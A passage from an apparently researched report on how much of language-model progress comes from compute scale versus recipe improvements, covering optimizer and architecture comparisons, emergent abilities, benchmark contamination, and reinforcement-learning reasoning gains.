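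Applying this treatment partway through PaLM's training produced a version of U-PaLM that matched the finished PaLM's average on 26 tests. That version took about 1.1 × 10^24 operations instead of 2.5 × 10^24, a compute-equivalent gain of 2.35. The finished versions of both models have 540 billion parameters and used almost the same compute, but U-PaLM scored higher, which makes this an unusually clear case of a recipe gain.

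The gain depended on the model and on how far its training had progressed. An 8-billion-parameter PaLM gained most in the middle of training and less towards the end, while the largest model's gain was still growing when training stopped. Tay and colleagues could test only three starting points for the largest model, compared with seven for the small one. They also had to compare test scores instead of loss, because losses from the two objectives are not comparable.

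The new objective may not account for all of the improvement. The extra steps used a learning rate that fell to a very low value, which usually improves a model by itself. Training PaLM further on its original objective with the same learning rates would separate the two effects.

### Transformer modifications in a shared codebase

By 2021, researchers had published dozens of modifications to the transformer, most with evidence of improvement, but few had become standard. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many of them in the T5 codebase. They compared each with a 223-million-parameter baseline that already included two improvements to the original transformer. They used the same training settings throughout, except for a few variants that needed a different optimizer. Most modifications gave no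 meaningful gain.

| Model | Parameters | Operations, relative to baseline | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline transformer | 223 million | 1.0 | 1.838 |
| SwiGLU | 223 million | 1.0 | 1.789 |
| RMSNorm | 223 million | 1.0 | 1.821 |
| Switch Transformer (mixture of experts) | 1.1 billion | 1.05 | 1.758 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 217 million | 0.9 | 1.863 |
| Dynamic convolution | 257 million | 1.1 | 2.047 |
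| Universal Transformer (reuses one block repeatedly) | 84 million | 3.6 | 2.053 |

The modifications that helped fell mostly into three groups: small changes such as SwiGLU, designs that had more parameters or trained more slowly, and ideas that their inventors had developed in the same codebase. The last group suggests that a gain can depend on details of the software. To check for mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct.

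*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer ideas and larger models. Its baseline includes SwiGLU and RMSNorm, so the newer ideas had to beat a model that already had the few changes that survived in 2021. The team tested 19 modifications in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, training each version on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and averaged the scores from 12 tests.

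Three runs of the baseline that differed only in their random seeds scored between 48.2% and 48.5%. Compared with that variation, six modifications seemed to help, six seemed to hurt and seven made no clear difference. But with 19 comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, and only two improvements remained significant after a strict correction for this. One was Softpick, which scored 49.2% and lets the attention mechanism ignore some tokens completely. The other, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

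The results for the larger models are more favorable than the paper's title suggests. Seven promising modifications completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. At 1.2 billion, the same seven had gained only 0.2 to 0.9. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have inflated all seven gains. But even the smallest gain at 3 billion is more than twice the spread among the three runs of the smaller baseline. Some of these changes probably help, and the tests at 1.2 billion may have been too noisy to detect it.

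### Optimizers and the shrinking speedup

Inventors of new optimizers often claim that their methods train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives before comparing them. For each optimizer, they adjusted one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss noticeably. They then measured each alternative's speedup by how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same final loss.

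Many earlier studies used the learning rate from GPT-3's recipe. Raising that setting alone made AdamW train a model with about 100 million parameters up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed without being better than AdamW.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Speedup after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | None of significance below 0.5 billion parameters |
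| MARS | 2 | Under 1.2 on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | Under 1.2 on average |
| Muon | 2 | About 1.3 below 0.5 billion parameters, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
| Soap | 1.4 | About 1.3 below 0.5 billion parameters, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |

The claim made for Soap held up best, and Soap's developers were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately. Sophia's developers had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best rate for AdamW unusually low.

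The speedups shrank as models grew. When models with 1.2 billion parameters were trained on 193 billion tokens, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but did not score higher on a set of standard tests, averaging 66.98 to AdamW's 67.15. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter. But for a fixed model size, the advantage of Muon, Soap and similar optimizers grew with the amount of training text.

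Newer work suggests the decline with size is avoidable. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes MuonH, a variant of Muon that holds the norm of the weight matrices constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, MuonH was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens per parameter, its loss was 0.04 below AdamW's. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers chose both runs' settings by hand.

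The size of a speedup depends partly on what is measured. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that a speedup can mean a saving in tokens, steps, operations or seconds, and calls its size "strongly protocol-dependent". *ARO* (2026) says that measuring the time to reach a target loss can exaggerate the gain. In such tests, the new optimizer often lowers its learning rate earlier than AdamW does, so the usual late drop in loss comes sooner.

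### How batch size changes the winner

Very small batches nearly close the gap between simple stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) tuned both optimizers for a 160-million-parameter model trained on 1.3 billion tokens, with sequences of 512 tokens.

| Sequences per batch | Adam's perplexity | SGD's perplexity | Difference in loss |
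|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 0.81 |

In a longer run with batches of 16 sequences, SGD slightly outperformed Adam on a 1-billion-parameter model. Larger batches mean fewer updates for the same amount of text, and of the two, only Adam makes more progress per update as batches grow.

Adam's compute-equivalent gain therefore has no single value, even at a fixed amount of compute. But developers need large batches to spread training over many chips, so SGD's success with small batches would not help them much in a large run. Comparing the optimizers at equal compute, each with its best batch size, would miss Adam's advantage with large batches.

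Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, found that batch size changes the ranking among modern optimizers too. They retuned five optimizers at every batch size and trained each model on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP was best with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012 in loss. With batches of 2 million tokens, it fell to third, 0.021 behind Shampoo, an older optimizer. Wen and colleagues had found Muon better than MARS, while a study from the same year found the reverse with much smaller batches. Batch size seems to explain most of that disagreement.

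### What counts as equal tuning

Tuning every method thoroughly takes a lot of compute. Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trials for one 24-million-parameter LSTM. The same number of full-length trials for GPT-3 would take about 4.7 × 10^26 operations. *ARO* calls exhaustive tuning "prohibitively expensive" for large models trained on a lot of text.

Researchers can tune small models and extrapolate the best settings to large ones. Wen and colleagues did this for their 1.2-billion-parameter models, and in a check with AdamW, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search. Predicting settings for a new batch size was less reliable. Dang and colleagues tried 216 rules for adjusting Muon's settings on a language model and 648 on an image classifier, and no single rule worked well for both. With large batches, two rules derived from theory did worse on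 the language model than leaving the settings unchanged.

Researchers also don't agree on what counts as equal tuning. *OLion* (2026), which introduces another optimizer, treats running each rival with the default settings from earlier work as fair. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports on a contest in which each optimizer must use one set of settings for nine tasks, which cover language and other kinds of data.

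| Rule | Studies | Methods it favors |
|---|---|---|
| The same settings for every method | Narang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues | Those that suit the baseline's settings |
| Default settings from earlier work | *OLion* | Those whose defaults happen to suit the new test |
| A separate search for each method | Melis and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, Dang and colleagues | Those with the best performance after extensive tuning |
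| One set of settings for many tasks | *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* | Those that need little tuning |

Tuning each recipe separately still leaves open how many trials each should get. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests whether a short extra phase before ordinary pretraining helps, and uses a language model to propose settings for every recipe, including the baseline, which reduces the risk that researchers try harder for their own method. But the baseline has four settings to tune, and the standard recipe with the extra phase has eight. Giving both the same number of trials would explore the baseline more thoroughly, while giving the other recipe more trials would let it use more research compute.

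Narang and colleagues defend fixed settings by arguing that a useful change should work without special tuning. They add that if unsuitable settings were the main problem, at least a few modifications should have happened to suit the settings used, yet very few helped. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and the best still had a loss of 2.265 after the early part of training, compared with 2.182 for the baseline.

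The argument is weaker when methods need very different settings. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. Shared settings also tend to favor the baseline, because researchers usually take them from the baseline, which has had years of tuning.

Still, ease of tuning is an advantage. A developer who can afford only one very large run may reasonably prefer a recipe that works with roughly correct settings to one that is slightly better after a thousand trials. Part of Adam's appeal is that it performs well over a wide range of settings, while SGD often needs careful adjustment. Comparing the two at their best settings shows how well each can perform, but not how much tuning each needs to get there.

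Good settings also have to be discovered. The retuned LSTM shows what the design could have done in 2014, but nobody had found those settings then. Retuning an old model therefore often shifts credit from architecture to tuning, both of which are part of the recipe. It takes credit away from scale only when the new model also used more compute, and few of these studies compared models that differed in compute.

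## Whether benchmark jumps come from scale

Careful tuning makes a comparison between two models fairer, but the result still depends on the test. A scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a sudden jump. Developers can also raise a score by training on questions like those in the test, or on the test questions themselves. Any of these can lead readers to attribute to scale a gain that came from the recipe, or the reverse.

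### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. They collected dozens of examples. On short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations. On MMLU, the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing with about 10^22 operations, and far better with 3 to 5 × 10^23.

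In at least one case, more compute fixed a failure that researchers had blamed on the training recipe. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. But PaLM improved sharply on the test when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, without the architectural changes they had suggested.

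Other cases favor the training recipe as the explanation. On 14 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3, which were larger and used more training compute, stayed near it. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from more code and multilingual text and from splitting numbers into single digits, but testing every difference separately would have taken too much compute. The short extra training that produced U-PaLM also let the model do several BIG-bench tasks it had failed before.

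### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most jumps come from how researchers score answers. Many tests give credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability p^10.

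| Accuracy per token | Exact match over ten tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 0.013 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Accuracy per token rises by 0.15 at every step, but exact match barely moves at first and then jumps from 0.11 to 0.60. A small test can hide the early progress. On a 100-question test, a model with a true exact-match rate of 0.001 will score zero about 90% of the time.

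Exact-match scoring also distorts how credit is divided between recipe and scale. Suppose a better recipe raises per-token accuracy from 0.65 to 0.80, and more compute then raises it to 0.95. Each adds 0.15 per token, but the exact-match score rises 9 points with the recipe and 49 with the compute, so compute appears to account for 84% of the gain. If the recipe had improved last, it would appear to account for the 84%. Researchers usually plot these jumps against scale, so in practice the distortion makes scale look more important.

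To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by counting wrong tokens. The jump disappeared, and performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept exact-match scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-bench, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified. Schaeffer and colleagues also created apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

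Larger models still did better under every score, so scale still had an effect. But these results weaken the claim that an ability needs some minimum scale.

### Evidence for real thresholds

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and that loss on six emergent tasks improved while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they added that jumps also occur in classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to produce a long answer exactly. Classification scoring is still all-or-nothing, because a model gets no credit for giving the right option a slightly higher probability.

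In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, with the same data, tokenizer and architecture, and tested them throughout training. At the same loss, models of different sizes scored about the same on 12 tests. On eight of these, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the mathematics test GSM8K in both languages, all three models stayed near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

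The MMLU and C-Eval thresholds remained under a continuous score, the probability of the correct answer. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved before the threshold. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, and the models did no better than that until their loss reached about 2.2. Much of the early improvement could therefore come from models becoming less confident in wrong guesses.

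Because the threshold is in loss rather than size, a small model can cross it with longer training. A better recipe can also lower loss, so even a real jump doesn't show whether compute or the recipe caused it. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer.

Averaging scores across easy and hard questions can also produce a jump. Wu and Lo (2024) separated the two groups in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. As models grew, scores on easy questions first rose and then fell, while scores on hard questions first fell and then rose. These trends cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until scores on easy questions began to rise again.

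Benchmark jumps may also come from luck in the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained to add numbers fell into separate clusters of good and bad results even when they differed only in their seed. The clusters appeared even though each model was scored on a continuous measure, its highest loss on any token. Researchers who train only one model at each size could therefore mistake a lucky run for evidence that an ability emerges at that size.

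*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These results are evidence that real transitions occur, but a transition in a small model cannot be evidence that large scale is necessary.

### Training on the test task

Developers often prepare models for the kinds of questions in benchmarks without using the test questions themselves. They may add instructions and worked answers to the pretraining text, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) treats this practice as legitimate but shows that it can make one recipe look much more efficient than another.

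They compared 56 base models, which have had no post-training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such preparation around then. They then fitted this formula:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, c is the point on the log scale where scores start to rise, and α is how fast they rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

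The researchers next fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant on both tests.

A statistically insignificant lead can still be real. The newer models had also raised the best score available at each level of compute, and after the equal practice this improvement was only a sixth as large. The newer models also tended to be overtrained, which uses compute less efficiently. Better recipes may have offset that inefficiency in cases such as Llama 3 8B, which closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar compute. Equal scores therefore do not mean that recipes had stopped improving.

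Two further experiments support the researchers' explanation. Fine-tuning only the older models on the practice questions raised their scores by an amount similar to the newer models' lead. Changing the form of a test also made that lead appear or disappear. In a cloze test, the model does not see a list of options, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

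| Test | Form | Newer models' lead before equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 7 points |
| MMLU | Cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag | Multiple choice | Large, similar to MMLU |
| ARC and HellaSwag | Cloze | Small, not significant |

Newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more. Memorized test questions are a less likely explanation for their lead on ARC and HellaSwag, because that lead depended on how the researchers presented the same questions.

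Training on the test task makes recipe progress look more general than it is. This could affect Anson Ho's comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 on MMLU. It could also affect DCLM-Baseline's advantage over FineWeb-Edu on MMLU, since DCLM-Baseline's classifier favored text that resembled questions and answers. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* selected pages directly for their resemblance to benchmark questions.

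Benchmarks can also exaggerate the need for scale when some models have had more training on similar tasks than others. Among older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10^22 operations of compute, even under the Brier score. After additional training on 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 operations, roughly 17 times less compute. A straight line relating scores to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before this additional training and 95% after.

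Without the practice, test scores can fail to show a real effect of scale. Every model in the Pythia family scored near chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so larger versions seemed no better than smaller ones. After practice, Pythia improved with compute much as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did.

### When test questions leak

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers enter the training data. It differs from training on the test task because a contaminated model can remember a particular answer without becoming better at similar questions. Contamination leads evaluators to overestimate the model's general ability, and it can also bias comparisons in favor of scale or a particular recipe.

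*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how test problems in the training data affect scores by adding up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test to the pretraining text of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Ten copies hardly changed scores, but about 100 raised them sharply. Scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized solutions without learning to solve the problems.

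Larger models gained more from the same number of copies of leaked questions, even though a hundred copies, about 140 million tokens, make up roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training text and only 2% of the largest model's. In a comparison across model sizes, some of the effect of leaked questions would therefore look like an effect of scale. Training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect of the leaked questions.

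Leakage can also make a recipe look impossibly efficient. For uncontaminated models, the researchers estimated an irreducible loss of 3.594 on the MATH test. Almost every model trained with even one copy of the test had a lower loss. On the fitted curve, no amount of compute would bring a clean model's loss that low, so the contaminated corpus would have an infinite compute-equivalent gain. That result depends on extrapolating from very small models.

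Post-training can change how the effect of contamination depends on scale. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that post-training could restore the effect of leaked questions and raise scores by up to 4 points. In mathematics, larger models benefited more from contamination than smaller ones after supervised fine-tuning, but less after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

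The effect of contamination can also fade, because models can forget leaked questions during later training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated this earlier finding and confirmed that repeating a leaked question more often increases its effect. Heavy repetition may still leave a lasting effect.

Rewording the questions does not always reveal a leak. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and a private fact needed to choose between them. Singh fine-tuned two versions of each model on the facts for opposite halves of the tasks, so for every task one version had seen the fact and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a chance level of about 25%. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points after Singh reworded the tasks and 2.8 to 5.6 after changes to their structure. Rewording can miss this kind of leak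 because a model can apply a learned fact to a new question, whereas it may not recognize a new version of a question whose solution it memorized word for word.

### Contamination in recent models

Leaks now affect some benchmarks that developers use to report progress. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs from public software projects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some original fixes or details of the task text. OpenAI also checked 138 tasks that its model o3 often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name or feature that the task description never mentioned. A model that has seen the original fix can meet such a requirement, while a model that is better at programming but has not seen the fix may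 fail.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four open base models on 20 tests. After each model answered a question, the researchers let it keep writing. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full with its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one of them. The researchers then recalculated each score, counting every leaked question as wrong.

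| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE fell from first place to last. Its adjusted score of 68.6 probably understates its ability, because it might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But the original ranking is poor evidence that Baidu had found a better training recipe.

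Writing new questions helps only for a time. According to Epoch AI, the 113 tasks in the programming test DeepSWE were written from scratch to limit contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro 83.8% on 89 of these tasks, but that their scores fell to 62.5% and 68.0% when the requirements or starting code changed. The drops could come from training aimed at the benchmark, from leaked tasks, or partly from the changes making the tasks harder.

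### What a comparison must hold fixed

Researchers need models that differ in compute but share a recipe, including the same preparation for the test, to measure the effect of scale, and models with equal compute to measure the effect of a recipe. Both comparisons require the same prompt format and scoring, and the test questions and answers must not appear in any of the training data. A score that gives partial credit reveals early progress, and several runs of each model show how much scores vary by chance.

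It is hard to prepare models equally once they are public. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. This can require a lot of data and compute, and suitable data may not exist. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead prepares models with reinforcement learning at test time, without separate training data. This made rankings on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MathQA agree more closely.

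Fine-tuning every model on the same practice questions also removes part of a recipe's contribution, since any practice questions in the original training data were part of that recipe. The benefit of that practice matters when choosing a model for multiple-choice exams, but an estimate of how much recipes have improved models in general should exclude it, or measure it separately by testing every model before and after the same fine-tuning.

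## Whether gains from reinforcement learning count as scale

Since late 2024, many of the largest gains on difficult tests have come from reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. These gains are hard to classify as either scale or recipe because the training method was new, but much of its benefit appears only when developers use more compute for training, answering, or both.

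### How reasoning models use compute

Developers make a reasoning model by giving a pretrained model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or coding tasks with automatic tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its steps in what researchers call a chain of thought. The program marks the attempts, and training makes the steps in successful ones more likely. As training continues, the model learns to make good use of much longer chains. An answer with 30 times as many tokens takes about 30 times as much compute.

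A reasoning model uses compute in pretraining, in reinforcement learning and in answering. The reinforcement learning method is part of the recipe, but the compute it uses is training compute and so counts as scale. Compute used for answering is in neither category, because the count usually includes only compute used before training ends. Comparing models by training compute will therefore attribute the benefit of longer answers to the recipe. Epoch AI, for example, counts the first reasoning models as software progress.

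### The size of the first gain

In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT series, then found the point on the curve that matched o1's score. Compared with GPT-4o, the gain was a factor of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

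The method could understate the gain, because the fitted curve's compute effect includes some of the later GPT models' recipe improvements. The largest estimates are also hypothetical, since there may not be enough text for the pretraining runs they describe.

The gain varied with the task. Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks and found almost no improvement on about 10% of them. Scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning helped little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. The tenfold figure therefore applies to mathematics and science questions with definite answers, which are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning.

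### Separating training from longer answers

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes it easier to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers, because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Ho and Berg assumed that it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. They compared the older model with both modes of the newer one and concluded that training and longer answers contributed about equally. For a tenfold gain, that means a factor of roughly 3 each. But even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the gain they credited to training came from longer answers.

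Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, corrected for this in October 2025 using the same data. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a line through them. The line gives the score Claude 3.7 Sonnet would get with answers as short as the older model's. The difference between that score and the older model's score is the gain from training at a fixed answer length. Ord credited the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

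| Test | Gain at the same answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share credited to longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares depend on the order in which Ord counted the two changes, as in the earlier example of four models. Ord counted training first and longer answers second. The reverse order would require a score for the older model writing up to 30 times as much, which the data do not include. If longer answers would have added nothing to the older model's score, training gets all 34 points on MATH when counted second, and an average of 20 over the two orders. If they would have added the full 28 points, training gets 6 points in either order. Training's average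 share on MATH could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 59%.

Ord acknowledges that reinforcement learning taught the model to use the longer chains. The calculation still shows that most of the improvement was available only to users who paid for much longer answers, and that cost recurs with every question.

### Returns to more reinforcement learning

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, one against compute used in reinforcement learning and the other against compute used in answering. On both charts, the score rose in a nearly straight line as compute increased on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord judged that each covered about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, longer answers raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised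 it only from about 33% to 66%.

By this reading, compute for reinforcement learning must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as compute for longer answers to produce the same improvement. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 gives some support, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold. Both charts show only competition mathematics, so the relationship may differ for other kinds of work.

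Ord also roughly compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times as much compute when answering to match the benefit of 100 times as much pretraining compute. Doubling the orders of magnitude gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute for the same benefit. The exact figure is unreliable because it combines two uncertain conversions, but it suggests that reinforcement learning uses compute much less efficiently than pretraining once both are large.

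Scaling up reinforcement learning still seemed to take little compute at first because developers began with so little of it. The next table shows how successive tenfold increases affect total training compute. Ord used values like those in the first two rows to illustrate o1 and o3, and a chart xAI presented in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the level in the third row.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Increase over the previous row |
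|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 5.5 times |

Suppose each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the score by the same amount. If we compare models by total training compute, the second row's improvement looks like a recipe gain, because total compute rose by only 9%. The fourth row's equal improvement looks largely like a gain from scale, even though the method is the same. Estimates based on total training compute will therefore attribute early gains from reinforcement learning to the recipe and later ones to scale. Counting reinforcement learning compute separately would avoid this, but companies rarely publish the figure.

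Companies also differ in how far they have scaled reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Google used less than 5% as much compute on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pretraining it, and that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5%.

More compute also helps little without more problems to practise on. One public project that Kourabi and Patel describe began with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, because each task needs a test that fails before the correct change and passes after it. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model. Practice copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each. These tasks are training data, so scaling up reinforcement learning usually means improving the recipe too.

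### OpenAI's shared base model

OpenAI's flagship models of 2024 and 2025 could offer an unusually clean comparison, because Kourabi and Patel report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so post-training alone drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. The scores below are from Epoch AI's September 2026 data for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Release | ECI |
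|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 |

If the report is right, OpenAI gained 24.5 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 without a new large pretraining run. That would show progress could continue for more than a year without one. It would not show that compute had become unimportant, because OpenAI was greatly increasing reinforcement learning and its models were writing longer answers, both of which use more compute.

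However, the evidence for a single shared base is weak. An earlier SemiAnalysis article also describes o1 as GPT-4o with reinforcement learning, but Ho and Berg think o3 may well have started from GPT-4.1. In that case, the fair comparison for o3 is with GPT-4.1, and its lead falls from 18.3 points to 9.5. In November 2026, the LessWrong user gw wrote in *gw's Shortform* that it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, but gw cites Kourabi and Patel's article for this, so the post is not independent confirmation.

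gw also cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a 2026 model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research. This fits a long gap between major base models, but it does not identify the base of o1, o3 or GPT-5. The claim that all three share GPT-4o remains an analysts' report, not something OpenAI has been shown to confirm.

### What GPT-4.5 shows about scale

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to make a much larger pretrained model, and many people found it disappointing. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes Josh You of Epoch AI as believing that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

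GPT-4.5 does better on the ECI, where it scored 3.3 points higher than that Claude model and higher than every earlier model that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning. It looked weak mainly in comparison with o1, which had come out two months earlier and scored five points higher.

The earlier Rosetta Stone study can help check whether pretraining had stopped producing gains. On that study's scale, GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 higher than GPT-4. Ord estimates that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much training compute. The returns measured from the Llama models imply that a tenfold increase adds between 0.28 and 0.46, so GPT-4.5 gained at least as much as its extra compute would predict. The remaining 0.03 to 0.21 seems small for nearly two years of recipe improvement. On MMLU-Pro, however, Mertens and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 scored below the level its compute predicted.

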